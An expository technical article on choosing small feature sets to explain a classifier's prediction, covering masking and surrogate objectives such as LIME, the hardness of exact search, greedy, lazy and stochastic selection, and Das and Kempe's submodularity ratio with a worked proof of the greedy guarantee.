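# Greedy search for small explanation feature sets and the submodularity ratio

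## Choosing the k features that best explain a prediction

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, such as a species to a photograph or a verdict to a loan application. Many classifiers are too large for anyone to see directly why they made a prediction, so researchers in explainable machine learning summarize how a model reached one prediction or how it behaves in general. One of the simplest summaries is a short list of input features (words, table columns, patches of an image) that account for the output. To produce the list, a practitioner chooses an *objective*, a rule that scores every set of features, and then looks for a small set with a high score. Trying every set usually takes too long, so the common shortcut is greedy forward selection, which adds one feature at a time, each time choosing the one that gives the highest score. How close the result comes to the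 best set depends on the objective. In 2011 Abhimanyu Das and David Kempe introduced the submodularity ratio, a number that depends on the objective and gives a provable bound on how far greedy selection can fall short of the best score.

In *Streaming Weak Submodularity* (2017), Elenberg, Dimakis and colleagues retrained Inception V3, an image-recognition network, to tell five kinds of flower apart. A segmentation algorithm cut each photograph into at most 30 superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. The task is to find, for example, the five patches that best explain why the network labels a photograph "daisy".

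The features are numbered 1 to n. S is a set of features, f(S) is its score, and k is the most features S can contain. In the flower case, n = 30 and k = 5.

### Masking, and two families of objective

An image network accepts only whole images, so it can't be run on five patches alone. *Masking* gets around this by keeping the features in S and replacing all the others. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which places more than two dozen explanation methods in one framework, lists the replacements in use. Some methods fill the gaps with zeros or another default value, some blur them, and some draw the missing values from a distribution, either ignoring the visible features or taking them into account. The choice of replacement is part of the objective, so the same set S can score differently under two fills. For example, a black fill barely changes a photograph of a black dog but greatly alters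 one of a polar bear.

Write x for the original photograph, x_S for the version that shows only S, and p(·) for the probability that the network gives to "daisy". The most direct objective is then

f(S) = p(x_S).

This is a *query objective*, meaning that scoring a set requires running the explained model on masked inputs. Elenberg and colleagues used this objective and warn that it is "neither monotone nor submodular in general". An objective is monotone if adding a feature never lowers the score, and submodular if a feature's contribution never grows as the set it joins gets larger.

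A *surrogate objective* scores a feature set indirectly. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed the best-known example, LIME, which works in four steps.

1. Make many variants z of the photograph by greying out random patches. Record each variant as a row z′ of ones (patch visible) and zeros (patch grey).
2. Run the network on every variant to get p(z).
3. Give each variant a weight π(z) that shrinks with its distance from the original.
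4. Fit a linear model w·z′ to the network's outputs, with at most K non-zero weights.

To turn this into a score for sets, let E(S) be the minimum of Σ π(z)(p(z) − w·z′)² over weights w that are zero outside S. The objective is the reduction in error, f(S) = E(∅) − E(S). A set scores well if a simple model built on those patches closely matches the network's output on pictures near the original. Adding a feature never lowers f, because the refitted model can give the new feature a weight of zero. Ribeiro and colleagues call the exact search for the best K features intractable and approximate it with Lasso, a regression that pushes most weights to zero.

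That good behaviour comes with a second gap between the score and the model. If two patches affect the network's output only when both are present, a weighted sum of patches describes the network badly. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a model which is highly non-linear even close to the input may have no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled variants and reporting it to the user.

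### Local or global, sufficient or contrastive

Query objectives also differ in two other ways. They can be *local*, scoring features for one input, or *global*, averaging over a distribution of inputs. They can also be *sufficient*, scoring high when fixing S preserves the prediction, or *contrastive*, scoring high when varying S changes it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the second distinction with a journal whose software rejects a manuscript. A sufficient reason is "It has more than ten pages and a font below 11 points, and nothing else about it matters." A contrastive reason is "A better motivation and two fewer formulas would have got it accepted."

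*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses one notation for all four combinations. Let h(x) be the label the model outputs for x, and let z be an input drawn from a distribution D.

| | Sufficient: hold S, redraw the rest | Contrastive: hold the rest, redraw S |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Pr[h(z) = h(x)], given that z agrees with x on S | Pr[h(z) ≠ h(x)], given that z agrees with x outside S |
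| Global | the local sufficient score, averaged over x drawn from D | the local contrastive score, averaged over x drawn from D |

The columns are two views of one quantity: the contrastive score of S equals one minus the sufficient score of everything outside S.

To illustrate the table, suppose three features are independent fair coin flips, 0 or 1, and a model outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 0), the local sufficient score of {1} is 1/2, because the output then depends on feature 2, and the score of {1, 2} is 1. The local contrastive scores of these sets are 1/2 and 3/4, respectively. The global sufficient score of {1} is 3/4 instead of 1/2, because feature 1 is 0 for half of all inputs, which fixes the output at 0.

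Global objectives need features that mean the same thing across inputs, as the columns of a loan table do. Patch 17 of one daisy photograph has no counterpart in another, so the flower case needs a local objective. p(x_S) is a local objective of the sufficient kind that uses a probability instead of a yes-or-no label.

### Best score at a given size, or smallest size for a given score

There are two ways to turn "small set, high score" into a problem, and both are common.

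- *Fixed-size problem:* among all sets with at most k features, find one with the highest f(S).
- *Smallest-set problem:* among all sets with f(S) ≥ δ, find one with the fewest features.

The flower experiment and the regression problem in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016) are both of the first type. In the regression problem, f(S) measures the best fit a model can reach using only the features in S. Bassan and colleagues study the second type.

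For exact solutions, the difference hardly matters. Anyone who can solve the fixed-size problem can also solve the smallest-set problem by trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the best score reaches δ. For approximate solutions, a guarantee for one problem needs a further argument before it can be applied to the other. Suppose the best five patches score 0.9, and a theorem guarantees that some fast method finds five patches scoring at least 63% of that, or about 0.57. The theorem doesn't establish how many more patches the method would need to reach 0.9. Now suppose a different theorem guarantees that a method reaches 0.9 with at most twice the minimum number of patches, so at most ten here. That theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum score for the first five.

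A weaker version of the smallest-set problem is to find a *subset-minimal* set, which reaches δ but has no smaller subset that does. Such a set need not be the smallest overall. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when feature 1 is 1 or when features 2 and 3 are both 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the set {2, 3} is subset-minimal because it guarantees the output and removing either feature loses that guarantee. But the smaller set {1} also guarantees the output.

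### What it costs to try everything

There are 142,506 ways to choose five patches from 30. At one second per run of the network, scoring them all takes about 40 hours for a single photograph, and Elenberg and colleagues report that one evaluation can take a few seconds. At a millisecond per run, it takes under three minutes, so exhaustive search is feasible on fast hardware for a case this small. But the number of sets grows quickly. Choosing 10 features from 50 gives 10,272,278,170 sets, which would take 325 years to score at one second each and four months at a millisecond each.

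Surrogate objectives take less computation per set, because LIME runs the network on its sampled variants once and then scores each set with a small regression. This allows a larger search, but trying every set can still be impractical. There are about 2.2 × 10^16 ways to choose ten words from a 200-word text, and scoring them all at 100,000 regressions a second would take some 7,000 years.

A cleverer method might skip nearly all of the sets, so the slowness of enumeration doesn't prove that the problem is hard. The evidence against such a method comes from complexity theory. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes", and a problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP. "Fast" means that the running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe that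 no NP-hard problem has a fast method.

Choosing the best features for a linear regression is NP-hard, whether the goal is the smallest set that brings the error below a given tolerance or the set of a fixed size with the lowest error. Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, proved this for the smallest set. According to Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019), in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda proved it for a fixed size in 1997, and both proofs start from the same problem, for which no fast method is known. Given m items and a list of triples of those items, the problem is to decide whether some of the triples together contain every item exactly once.

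To express the puzzle as a regression problem, we represent each triple as a feature, a column of m numbers with ones at its three items and zeros elsewhere. The target is a column of m ones. Any m/3 features together have at most m non-zero entries. To reproduce the target without error, they must have a non-zero entry in each of the m rows, so no two of them can overlap. A perfect fit with m/3 features therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and a fast algorithm for best-subset regression would solve the puzzle.

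Query objectives are no easier to optimize, even for models considered easy to interpret. Barceló and colleagues studied the strictest local sufficient objective, δ = 1, where fixing S must preserve the label for every setting of the other features. They asked how hard it is to decide whether such a set with at most k features exists.

The problem is easy for a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. One can rank the features by how strongly each supports the current label and check whether the top k are enough. For a decision tree the problem is NP-complete, which means it is NP-hard but a proposed set can be checked quickly. For a multilayer neural network it is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe to be harder still. Even checking a proposed set is then intractable in the worst case, because certifying that five given features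 force the label requires showing that no setting of the other features changes it.

*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that finding a smallest feature set remains hard for decision trees even when the set only has to preserve the label with probability at least δ, for any fixed δ in (0, 1]. It also shows that the problem is tractable for trees with a bounded "split number". A smallest contrastive set, meaning the smallest change that flips the model's output, is easy to find for a decision tree but NP-hard to find for a neural network.

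These are worst-case results about growing inputs. If k stays at five, the number of sets grows only as the fifth power of n, which is polynomial. The regression proof also doesn't show that the matrices LIME builds from randomly greyed photographs resemble the ones built from the puzzle. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, the results rule out a fast method that finds the best set for every model, input and k. Any fast general method must therefore return a set that is worse than the best on some inputs, so a bound on the shortfall is useful. For local query objectives, even a bound can be impossible to guarantee.

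### Why small sets, and what a high score means

A whole photograph is always sufficient to determine the label a model gives it, but it is useless as an explanation. Barceló and colleagues note that a sufficient reason tells the reader more about the decision when it fixes fewer features. Small sets are also easier to read. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that nobody can follow an explanation in which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if it shows every weight.

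They also tested whether short explanations help. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to separate huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw which patches LIME picked out, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment was small, the participants were trained, and the flaw is easy to see once someone points it out, but the effect is large.

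Unlike snow, high-scoring sets are often unrecognisable to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for small sets of pixels that keep a network at least 99% confident when all other pixels are set to the dataset's average value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, these sets covered less than 5% of the image on average, and people could not see anything meaningful in them. The networks were on average 1 to 4 percentage points more confident on 5% of the pixels than on the full image, so this query objective can fall as features are added back.

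Carter and colleagues found that new networks trained only on the surviving pixels classified equally sparse test images almost as well as networks trained on full images. This suggests that the pixels carry real statistical signal and aren't just accidents of masking. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the original network's prediction guided the choice of pixels, and the pattern of surviving pixels may itself reveal the label. The sets also appear to be specific to the network they were chosen for. Pixels chosen for one network let it classify 94.8% of the images correctly, while a second network with the same architecture and training data, but a different random start, classified between 25% and 30% correctly from those same pixels.

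A score of f = 0.99 means that the network outputs 0.99 when these patches are visible and this fill covers everything else. Concluding that the network classified the image as a daisy because of these patches requires further assumptions, above all that the network responds to a mostly grey picture much as it does to a photograph. A better search can't justify these assumptions. Even the set that maximizes f is only the best under the chosen objective, and if that objective rewards meaningless pixels, the set may consist of them.

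## How greedy forward selection works and what it costs

Greedy forward selection works as follows.

1. Start with the empty set, S = ∅.
2. For each feature i outside S, compute f(S ∪ {i}).
3. Add the feature with the highest result to S.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until S contains k features.

The increase f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) is the *marginal gain* of feature i. Since f(S) is the same for every candidate in a round, the feature with the highest score in step 3 also has the largest marginal gain.

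To choose five patches from 30, greedy selection scores 30 single patches in the first round, the 29 pairs that include the chosen patch in the second, and so on. The total is 30 + 29 + 28 + 27 + 26 = 140 evaluations, compared with 142,506 for exhaustive search. Choosing k features from n takes kn − k(k − 1)/2 evaluations, which is never more than kn. Ten features from 50 take 455 evaluations instead of ten billion, and ten words from a 200-word text take 1,955 instead of 2.2 × 10^16.

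The practitioner must decide whether to stop when every remaining patch would lower the score, which can happen with a query objective such as p(x_S). Stopping there gives a shorter explanation but can miss two patches that help only together, because neither raises the score when added alone.

### What one evaluation costs

If each run of the network takes a second, the search for five patches with a query objective takes two minutes and 20 seconds instead of 40 hours. The images within a round don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can handle them as one batch, but the rounds have to run in sequence. If the fill draws the missing values from a distribution, the score is an average over many draws. With 100 draws per set, 140 evaluations require 14,000 runs.

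With a surrogate objective, one evaluation is a small regression on stored outputs. A common score is R², the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the regression accounts for. It equals the error reduction E(∅) − E(S) divided by E(∅), if both fits include a constant term. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, use a formula that makes it cheap to compute. Rescale every feature and the target to mean 0 and variance 1. Let b_S be the list of correlations between the features in S and the target, and C_S the table of correlations among those features. Then

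R²(S) = b_Sᵀ C_S⁻¹ b_S.

The computer calculates all the correlations once. After that, scoring a set of five features means solving five equations in five unknowns, however many samples there are.

Most of the surrogate's computation happens earlier, when the network runs on the sampled variants. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest of 1,000 decision trees from 5,000 samples, and around ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception image network. Most of that difference presumably comes from running the network.

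For a small search, querying the model directly can take fewer runs than fitting a surrogate. Selecting five patches from 30 takes 140 runs of the network, while LIME by default runs it on 1,000 variants of an image before selecting anything. As n and k grow, a direct search needs more runs, whereas the surrogate uses the same stored outputs for every set the search tries. Those outputs also serve every label, since each run returns probabilities for all of them. A direct search for a second label can reuse the first round's runs, but it can reuse later runs only where both searches try the same set.

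### Cheaper selection rules

An example with three features shows how greedy selection differs from faster related methods. Suppose a bank wants to find the two columns of its loan table that best reproduce its model's scores for past applicants, as measured by R². Income has a correlation of 0.6 with the model's score, years in the current job 0.3, and debt 0.24. Income and debt have a correlation of 0.8 because high earners borrow more. Years in the current job is uncorrelated with both.

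| Columns in S | R² |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.36 |
| Job years | 0.09 |
| Debt | 0.06 |
| Income, job years | 0.45 |
| Income, debt | 0.52 |
| Job years, debt | 0.15 |

Greedy selection picks income first and debt second, which is the best pair. Among applicants with the same income, more debt goes with a lower score, so debt improves the regression once income is in the set, even though it looks almost useless on its own.

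The alternative that needs the least computation is to score each feature alone and keep the top k. Das and Kempe call this the *oblivious* rule. It takes n evaluations, 30 in the flower case, which can all run at once. In the loan table it picks income and job years, for an R² of 0.45. It also makes the opposite mistake of picking redundant features. If the table listed both monthly and annual salary, each would score highly alone, and the rule could pick both although the second adds nothing. Elenberg and colleagues note that the rule ignores dependencies and redundancies among features.

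*Orthogonal matching pursuit* accounts for the features already chosen, but it fits only one regression per round instead of one per candidate. After each fit, it computes the residual, the part of the target that the regression on S leaves unexplained. It then adds the feature with the largest absolute covariance with the residual. Elenberg and colleagues extend the rule to other fits, such as logistic regression, by replacing the residual with a gradient. The gradient has one entry per feature, which measures how fast the fit would improve if that feature's weight moved from its current value. The rule picks the feature whose entry has the largest absolute value.

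This can lead to a different choice from forward selection. An identity in Das and Kempe's proof shows why:

(covariance of feature i with the residual)² = (marginal gain of i) × (variance of i that S doesn't explain).

After income is in the set, job years have a covariance of 0.3 with the residual. Income explains none of the variance in job years, so their marginal gain is 0.3² = 0.09. Debt has a covariance of 0.24 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.24 with the residual. Income explains 0.64 of the variance in debt, leaving 0.36, so debt's marginal gain is 0.24² / 0.36 = 0.16. Forward selection adds debt, which has the larger gain, while matching pursuit adds job years, which have the larger absolute covariance. Matching pursuit underrates features that are correlated with those already in the set. If the features are uncorrelated, the two rules agree.

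Das and Kempe warn that some of the literature calls forward selection "orthogonal matching pursuit", so it helps to check the selection rule before applying a theorem. Matching pursuit also needs a fitted model with weights behind the score, but the query objective p(x_S) has no regression and therefore no residual.

### Skipping evaluations: lazy and stochastic greedy

*Lazy greedy* tries to make the same picks as plain greedy with fewer evaluations. It keeps every feature's most recently computed gain in a list, sorted from high to low. In each new round it does the following.

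1. Recompute the gain of the feature at the top of the list.
2. If the new value is still at least as large as every other number on the list, add that feature to S.
3. Otherwise, move the feature down to its new place and return to step 1.

To choose five patches from 30, lazy greedy needs 30 evaluations in the first round. If the top-ranked patch stays on top after it is re-evaluated in each later round, those rounds take one evaluation each, for a total of 34 instead of the 140 that standard greedy needs. In the worst case, lazy greedy needs all 140.

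The shortcut relies on submodularity, which means that a feature's gain never grows as the set gets larger, so an old gain is an upper bound on the current one. If a feature's fresh gain is at least as large as every other feature's old gain, it is also at least as large as their current gains, and lazy greedy doesn't need to compute them. Without submodularity, an old gain can be lower than the current one, and lazy greedy may never recompute it.

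This happens in the loan table. After the first round, the listed gains are income 0.36, job years 0.09 and debt 0.06. Lazy greedy adds income and recomputes the gain of job years, which is still 0.09. Because this exceeds debt's old gain of 0.06, it adds job years and stops. But adding income raised debt's gain to 0.16, so plain greedy would have picked debt. The error isn't visible in the output. Lazy greedy therefore isn't safe for refitted regressions in general, even though they are better behaved than query objectives. Das and Kempe mention that R² is submodular when there are no "conditional suppressors", but they describe this condition as strong, and the loan table violates it.

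*Stochastic greedy* saves evaluations by scoring only a random sample of the remaining features in each round and adding the best one in the sample. *Lazier Than Lazy Greedy* (2014) sets the sample size at (n/k) · ln(1/ε), where ε is a small, user-chosen tolerance. Over k rounds this takes about n · ln(1/ε) evaluations, regardless of k. The sample size comes from bounding the chance that the first round's sample misses all k features of the best set. For s random draws, that chance is at most (1 − k/n)^s, which is at most ε at this sample size.

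When choosing five patches from 30 with ε = 0.1, the search scores 14 patches per round, so it takes 70 evaluations instead of 140. The first sample misses all five of the best patches about 3% of the time. With ε = 0.01, the sample grows to 28 patches and the search takes almost as many evaluations as plain greedy. The reduction is greater in larger searches. Choosing ten words from 200 with ε = 0.1 takes 470 evaluations instead of 1,955. *Submodlib* (2022), which describes a software library for such searches, rates stochastic greedy as substantially faster than both the plain and lazy versions.

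Stochastic greedy does not reuse gains from earlier steps, so it can run on any objective. However, the proof in *Lazier Than Lazy Greedy* covers only monotone submodular objectives and bounds the average result over random samples. The randomness is a drawback for explanations because two runs on the same photograph can return different patches, which the user may mistake for a change in the model's behaviour unless the software fixes the random seed.

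### What the order of picks gives, and what it rules out

Each greedy set contains the one before it, so a single run up to k = 10 also produces the greedy sets of every smaller size without extra computation.

Greedy selection produces a curve of score against size. In the loan table the curve is 0.36, 0.52, 0.61 for one, two and three columns. A user who doesn't know what k should be can stop where the curve flattens, or at the first size that reaches a target score δ. Stopping at δ is the greedy answer to the smallest-set problem. Stopping where the curve flattens is only safe if the objective is submodular, since otherwise a later pick can have a larger gain than an earlier one. RLScore's *Feature selection*, a manual page for a machine-learning library, shows how to attach a function that runs after each pick, for example to track the prediction error on test data.

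Greedy selection also ranks the features, from first pick to last. The ranking reflects how much each feature added to the earlier picks rather than how much it matters alone. In the loan table, debt comes second even though it has the lowest score of the three features by itself.

The same nesting means that greedy selection never removes a column it has picked. Suppose that a different bank's model adds salary and savings, two uncorrelated columns that count equally. The table also contains a credit rating, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the model's score and is otherwise noise. The rating alone has an R² of 0.64, while salary and savings have 0.5 each, so greedy selection starts with the rating. Adding either salary or savings then raises R² to only 0.74, although salary and savings together reach 1. With three columns greedy selection also reaches 1, but the rating now contributes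 nothing and still takes up a place in the explanation.

*Backward elimination* starts with all n features and repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers the score least, until k remain. In this example it removes the rating first, without lowering the score, and finds the perfect pair. But it can't undo a removal either. If the user wants a single column, backward elimination keeps salary or savings, with an R² of 0.5, while forward selection finds the rating, with an R² of 0.64.

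Backward elimination also takes more evaluations when k is small. Going from 30 patches to five takes 30 + 29 + … + 6 = 450 evaluations. For a query objective, the extra evaluations may be worthwhile because the early rounds run the network on nearly complete photographs. Forward selection begins with nearly blank ones, which are less like anything the network saw in training. If k is small, both methods end up running the network on mostly masked images, so this advantage applies only to the early decisions.

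*Beam search* keeps several sets at each size instead of one. With a width of w, it tries adding each unused feature, one at a time, to each of the w best sets, then keeps the w highest-scoring results. A width of 1 is greedy selection, and a width large enough to keep every set is exhaustive search. A width of 2 is enough for the credit-rating example, because the search keeps either salary or savings alongside the rating and finds the perfect pair in the next round. The best sets of different sizes may not be nested, so the user still gets a score curve but may lose the single ranking of features.

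The next table compares the number of evaluations needed to select five features out of 30. Each evaluation is a run of the network for a query objective, or a regression for a surrogate.

| Method | Selection rule | Cost for 5 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Keep the k best individual scores | 30 evaluations |
| Greedy forward selection | Add the largest marginal gain | 140 evaluations |
| Lazy greedy | The same, with old gains as upper bounds | 34 to 140 evaluations |
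| Stochastic greedy, ε = 0.1 | Add the largest gain in a random sample | 70 evaluations |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | Add the largest covariance with the residual | 5 regressions and 140 covariances |
| Backward elimination | Remove the smallest loss | 450 evaluations |
| Beam search, width 3 | Keep the 3 best sets of each size | At most 360 evaluations |

### Where LIME uses greedy selection

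After LIME's software package has sampled, queried and weighted the variants, it fits the linear model in two stages. It first selects features, then refits the model on them. The package offers several options for the selection stage, including greedy selection. The main ones work as follows.

- *Forward selection* is the greedy algorithm with weighted R² as the objective. In each round the code fits a separate regression, without any penalty on the weights, for every remaining feature and keeps the best. If two features tie, the one that comes first in the table wins.
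- *Highest weights* fits one regression on all features, with a slight penalty on large weights. It multiplies each weight by the feature's value in the original input and keeps the K largest products, ignoring their signs. This resembles the oblivious rule in ranking all the features at once, but the weights come from a joint fit, so they do reflect correlations.
- *Lasso path* fits a series of regressions with different penalties and takes the least penalized one that has at most K non-zero weights.

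Ribeiro and colleagues describe selecting features with the lasso in their paper, but the package's default setting, "auto", uses forward selection if the user asks for six features or fewer and the highest-weights method otherwise. R-universe's *Package 'lime'*, the documentation for the R version, gives the same threshold.

Most users who keep the default settings will therefore not get a greedy explanation. The default number of features is 10 for tables, which is above the threshold, and 100,000 for images, which in practice means every patch. The function that displays an image explanation shows, by default, the five patches with the largest positive weights, so a picture of five highlighted patches can come from two different procedures. If the user kept the defaults, the patches are the top five in a ranking from a regression on all patches. If the user asked for five features at the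 start, forward selection chose them, and the display may show fewer than five because it leaves out patches with negative weights. A guarantee for greedy selection applies at most to the explanation built by forward selection.

After selection, the package refits the chosen features with a stronger penalty than it used during selection, and returns them sorted by the size of their new weights. The user can get the order of the picks, and with it the ranking and the score curve, only by calling the selection function directly. The reported R² comes from the refit, so it can be slightly lower than the score that forward selection reached. The refit can also shrink the weight of an early pick that later picks made redundant, such as the credit rating, but it can't replace that feature with another.

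## The submodularity ratio and the proof of the greedy guarantee

In the credit-rating example, greedy selection reached an R² of 0.74 with two columns, while the best pair reached 1. The submodularity ratio of Das and Kempe, written γ (gamma), limits how large such a shortfall can be. It compares what features add individually with what they add together. The proof of this limit takes four short steps and extends a 1978 argument that covered only submodular objectives.

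### Monotone and submodular objectives

An objective f is *monotone* if f(A) ≤ f(B) whenever A is a subset of B. R² is monotone, but Khanna, Elenberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* that adjusted R², which penalizes each extra feature, is not.

An objective is *submodular* if gains never grow as the set does: whenever A is a subset of B and feature i is outside B,

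f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B).

If the inequality is always reversed, the objective is *supermodular*. To check submodularity, it is enough to compare sets that differ by one feature, because if adding one feature never raises another feature's gain, adding several in turn can't raise it either.

Coverage functions are the standard example of objectives with both properties. Suppose a spam filter blocked 12 emails, and a user wants the two words that best account for them. Let f(S) be the number of blocked emails that contain at least one word in S.

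| Word | Blocked emails that contain it |
|---|---|
| urgent | 3 to 9 |
| prize | 1 to 6 |
| invoice | 7 to 12 |

Adding a word to S never reduces the number of covered emails, so f is monotone. A word's marginal gain is the number of emails that contain it but contain no word already in S. Adding other words to S can only remove emails from this count, so the gain never increases and f is submodular.

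Greedy selection still misses the best pair. It starts with "urgent", which covers seven emails. "Invoice" covers six on its own but adds only three to those, and "prize" adds only two. Greedy selection therefore ends with "urgent" and "invoice", which cover 10 emails, while "prize" and "invoice" cover all 12.

### Das and Kempe's ratio

Submodularity fails when one feature makes another more useful. In the loan table, debt's gain rose from 0.06 to 0.16 once income was in the set. The submodularity ratio measures how far such effects go in the worst case:

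γ_{U,k} = min over L and S of  Σ_{i ∈ S} [f(L ∪ {i}) − f(L)] / [f(L ∪ S) − f(L)],

where L is a subset of U, and S has at most k features, none of them in L. The symbols read as follows.

- L is what greedy selection already has.
- S is a group of features that could be added. In this formula, S is not the explanation itself.
- The numerator is the sum of the individual gains, with each feature in S joining L by itself.
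- The denominator is the joint gain, with all of S joining L at once.
- U limits which sets L can be. For the greedy guarantee, U is the final greedy set, so L can be any part of it, including the empty set.
- k is the largest size that S can have, which is also the size of the explanation.

For example, when L = ∅ and S = {income, debt}, the individual gains are 0.36 and 0.06 and the joint gain is 0.52, so the fraction is about 0.8. If two features raise the score only when both are present, their individual gains are zero and so is the fraction. γ is the smallest fraction over all permitted choices of L and S.

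γ is never above 1, because the numerator and denominator are equal when S contains a single feature. If f is submodular, γ is exactly 1. To see why, add the features of S to L one at a time. The joint gain is the sum of the gains along the way, and none of these is larger than the gain the same feature would have had by joining L alone. The converse also holds. If the fraction is at least 1 for every L and every pair S = {i, j}, then rearranging the inequality shows that j's gain never rises when i joins L. An objective is *weakly submodular* if it is monotone and its ratio has a positive lower bound.

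The fraction has no value when the joint gain is zero. Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, avoid the division by defining γ as the largest number for which

sum of individual gains ≥ γ × joint gain

holds for all sets. When both sides are zero, every γ satisfies this, so these cases don't matter.

Definitions also differ in which sets they include. Feldman and Ward (2026), in *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint*, compare all pairs of sets, which makes γ a property of the objective alone. Das and Kempe's γ_{U,k} considers fewer sets, so it is at least as large and gives at least as strong a guarantee. Bian and colleagues also define a "greedy" ratio, which restricts L to the sets that greedy selection passes through. This ratio is often larger still, but it depends on the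 run, so it can't be known in advance.

None of these ratios is easy to compute. Even with L = ∅, Das and Kempe's version has a fraction for every set S of up to k features, so checking them all takes at least as much work as exhaustive search. Harshaw, Feldman and colleagues (2019) remark in *Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* that γ is very rarely known exactly unless the objective is submodular, and that often only a crude lower bound is available. The theorem needs only a lower bound, and for linear regression one can be derived from the correlations among the features.

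### The proof in four steps

Let G_i be the greedy set after i picks, and let O be the best set of size k. The *gap* after i picks is f(O) − f(G_i). Write γ for γ_{U,k}, where U = G_k is the final greedy set, and assume f(∅) = 0. Das and Kempe gave the argument for R², and Elenberg and colleagues wrote it out for other objectives.

1. Let S be the features of O that greedy selection hasn't picked yet. Adding all of them to G_i produces a set that contains O, so this set scores at least f(O). The joint gain of S is therefore at least as large as the gap. *Premise: f is monotone.*
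2. By the definition of γ, with L = G_i, the individual gains of the features in S sum to at least γ times their joint gain. They therefore sum to at least γ times the gap. *Premise: γ is positive.*
3. S has at most k features, so at least one of them has a gain of at least γ/k times the gap. Greedy selection picks the largest gain available, so its next pick raises the score by at least this much. *Premise: greedy selection evaluates f exactly.*
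4. Each pick therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ/k of the gap. The gap starts at f(O), so after k picks it is at most (1 − γ/k)^k · f(O). *Premise: f(∅) = 0.*

The greedy score is f(O) minus the remaining gap. Because 1 − x is never larger than e^(−x), this gives

f(G_k) ≥ [1 − (1 − γ/k)^k] · f(O) ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) · f(O).

With γ = 1, greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978) proved this for monotone submodular objectives in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*. Das and Kempe's generalization changes only the second step of the proof. Submodularity ensures that the individual gains sum to at least the joint gain, while the general proof assumes only that they sum to at least a fraction γ of it.

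In the spam filter example, the gap starts at 12 emails. With γ = 1 and k = 2, the first pick must close at least half of the gap, or six emails. "Urgent" covers seven, which leaves a gap of five. The second pick must cover at least 2.5 more, and "invoice" covers three. The final gap is two emails, which is within the theorem's limit of 12 × (1/2)² = 3.

The proof compares scores and doesn't show that greedy selection picks any of O's features. Bian and colleagues prove that the worst case arises when the greedy set and the best set share no features. So a user can't learn from the guarantee which features belong to the best explanation, even when γ is high.

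### Measuring the score from the empty set

R² is zero when no feature is in the set, and so is the local contrastive objective, because a prediction can't change if nothing varies. The local sufficient objective starts above zero, because with no feature fixed, the probability that the label stays the same is the share of inputs that have this label. In the earlier example, where the model outputs 1 when two coin flips are both 1, that share is 1/4. Similarly, a flower network usually gives "daisy" some probability even when every patch is grey.

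Elenberg and colleagues handle this by subtracting the starting value and working with f(S) − f(∅). The subtraction doesn't change any marginal gain, so greedy selection makes the same picks and γ stays the same. The guarantee then applies to the improvement over the empty set:

f(G_k) − f(∅) ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) · [f(O) − f(∅)].

Suppose a bank's model approves 70% of applicants, and an analyst wants to explain one approval. The empty set scores 0.7 and the best set of k columns scores 0.95, an improvement of 0.25. If γ were 0.4, the greedy set would be guaranteed at least 33% of that improvement, or about 0.08, so it would score at least 0.78. Applying the 33% to the raw score would give a valid but useless bound of 0.31, since the empty set already scores 0.7.

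A percentage guarantee on the raw score can be false when scores start below zero. Log-probabilities, for example, are never positive. If the best set scores −0.05, 33% of that is about −0.02, which no set can reach because it is higher than the best score.

### How large the guarantee is

The table gives the guarantee for several values of γ. The middle column holds for every k, while the last column uses the slightly stronger bound 1 − (1 − γ/k)^k with k = 5, as in the flower case.

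| γ | Guaranteed share of the best score, any k | Guaranteed share, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 41% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10% |

For small γ, the guarantee is only slightly below γ. With γ = 0.1, a greedy explanation could have a tenth of the best score and still satisfy the theorem. The guarantee covers the worst case over all objectives with a given ratio. A particular search can do far better, but the theorem gives no way to tell how much better.

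The proof also extends to selection rules that need less computation. If a rule always picks a feature with at least a fraction c of the largest available gain, the third step holds with cγ/k in place of γ/k, and the guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−cγ). In the loan table, orthogonal matching pursuit picked a feature with a gain of 0.09 when 0.16 was available, so c was about 0.56 in that round. Das and Kempe prove their bound for matching pursuit this way, with a c that depends on the correlations among the features.

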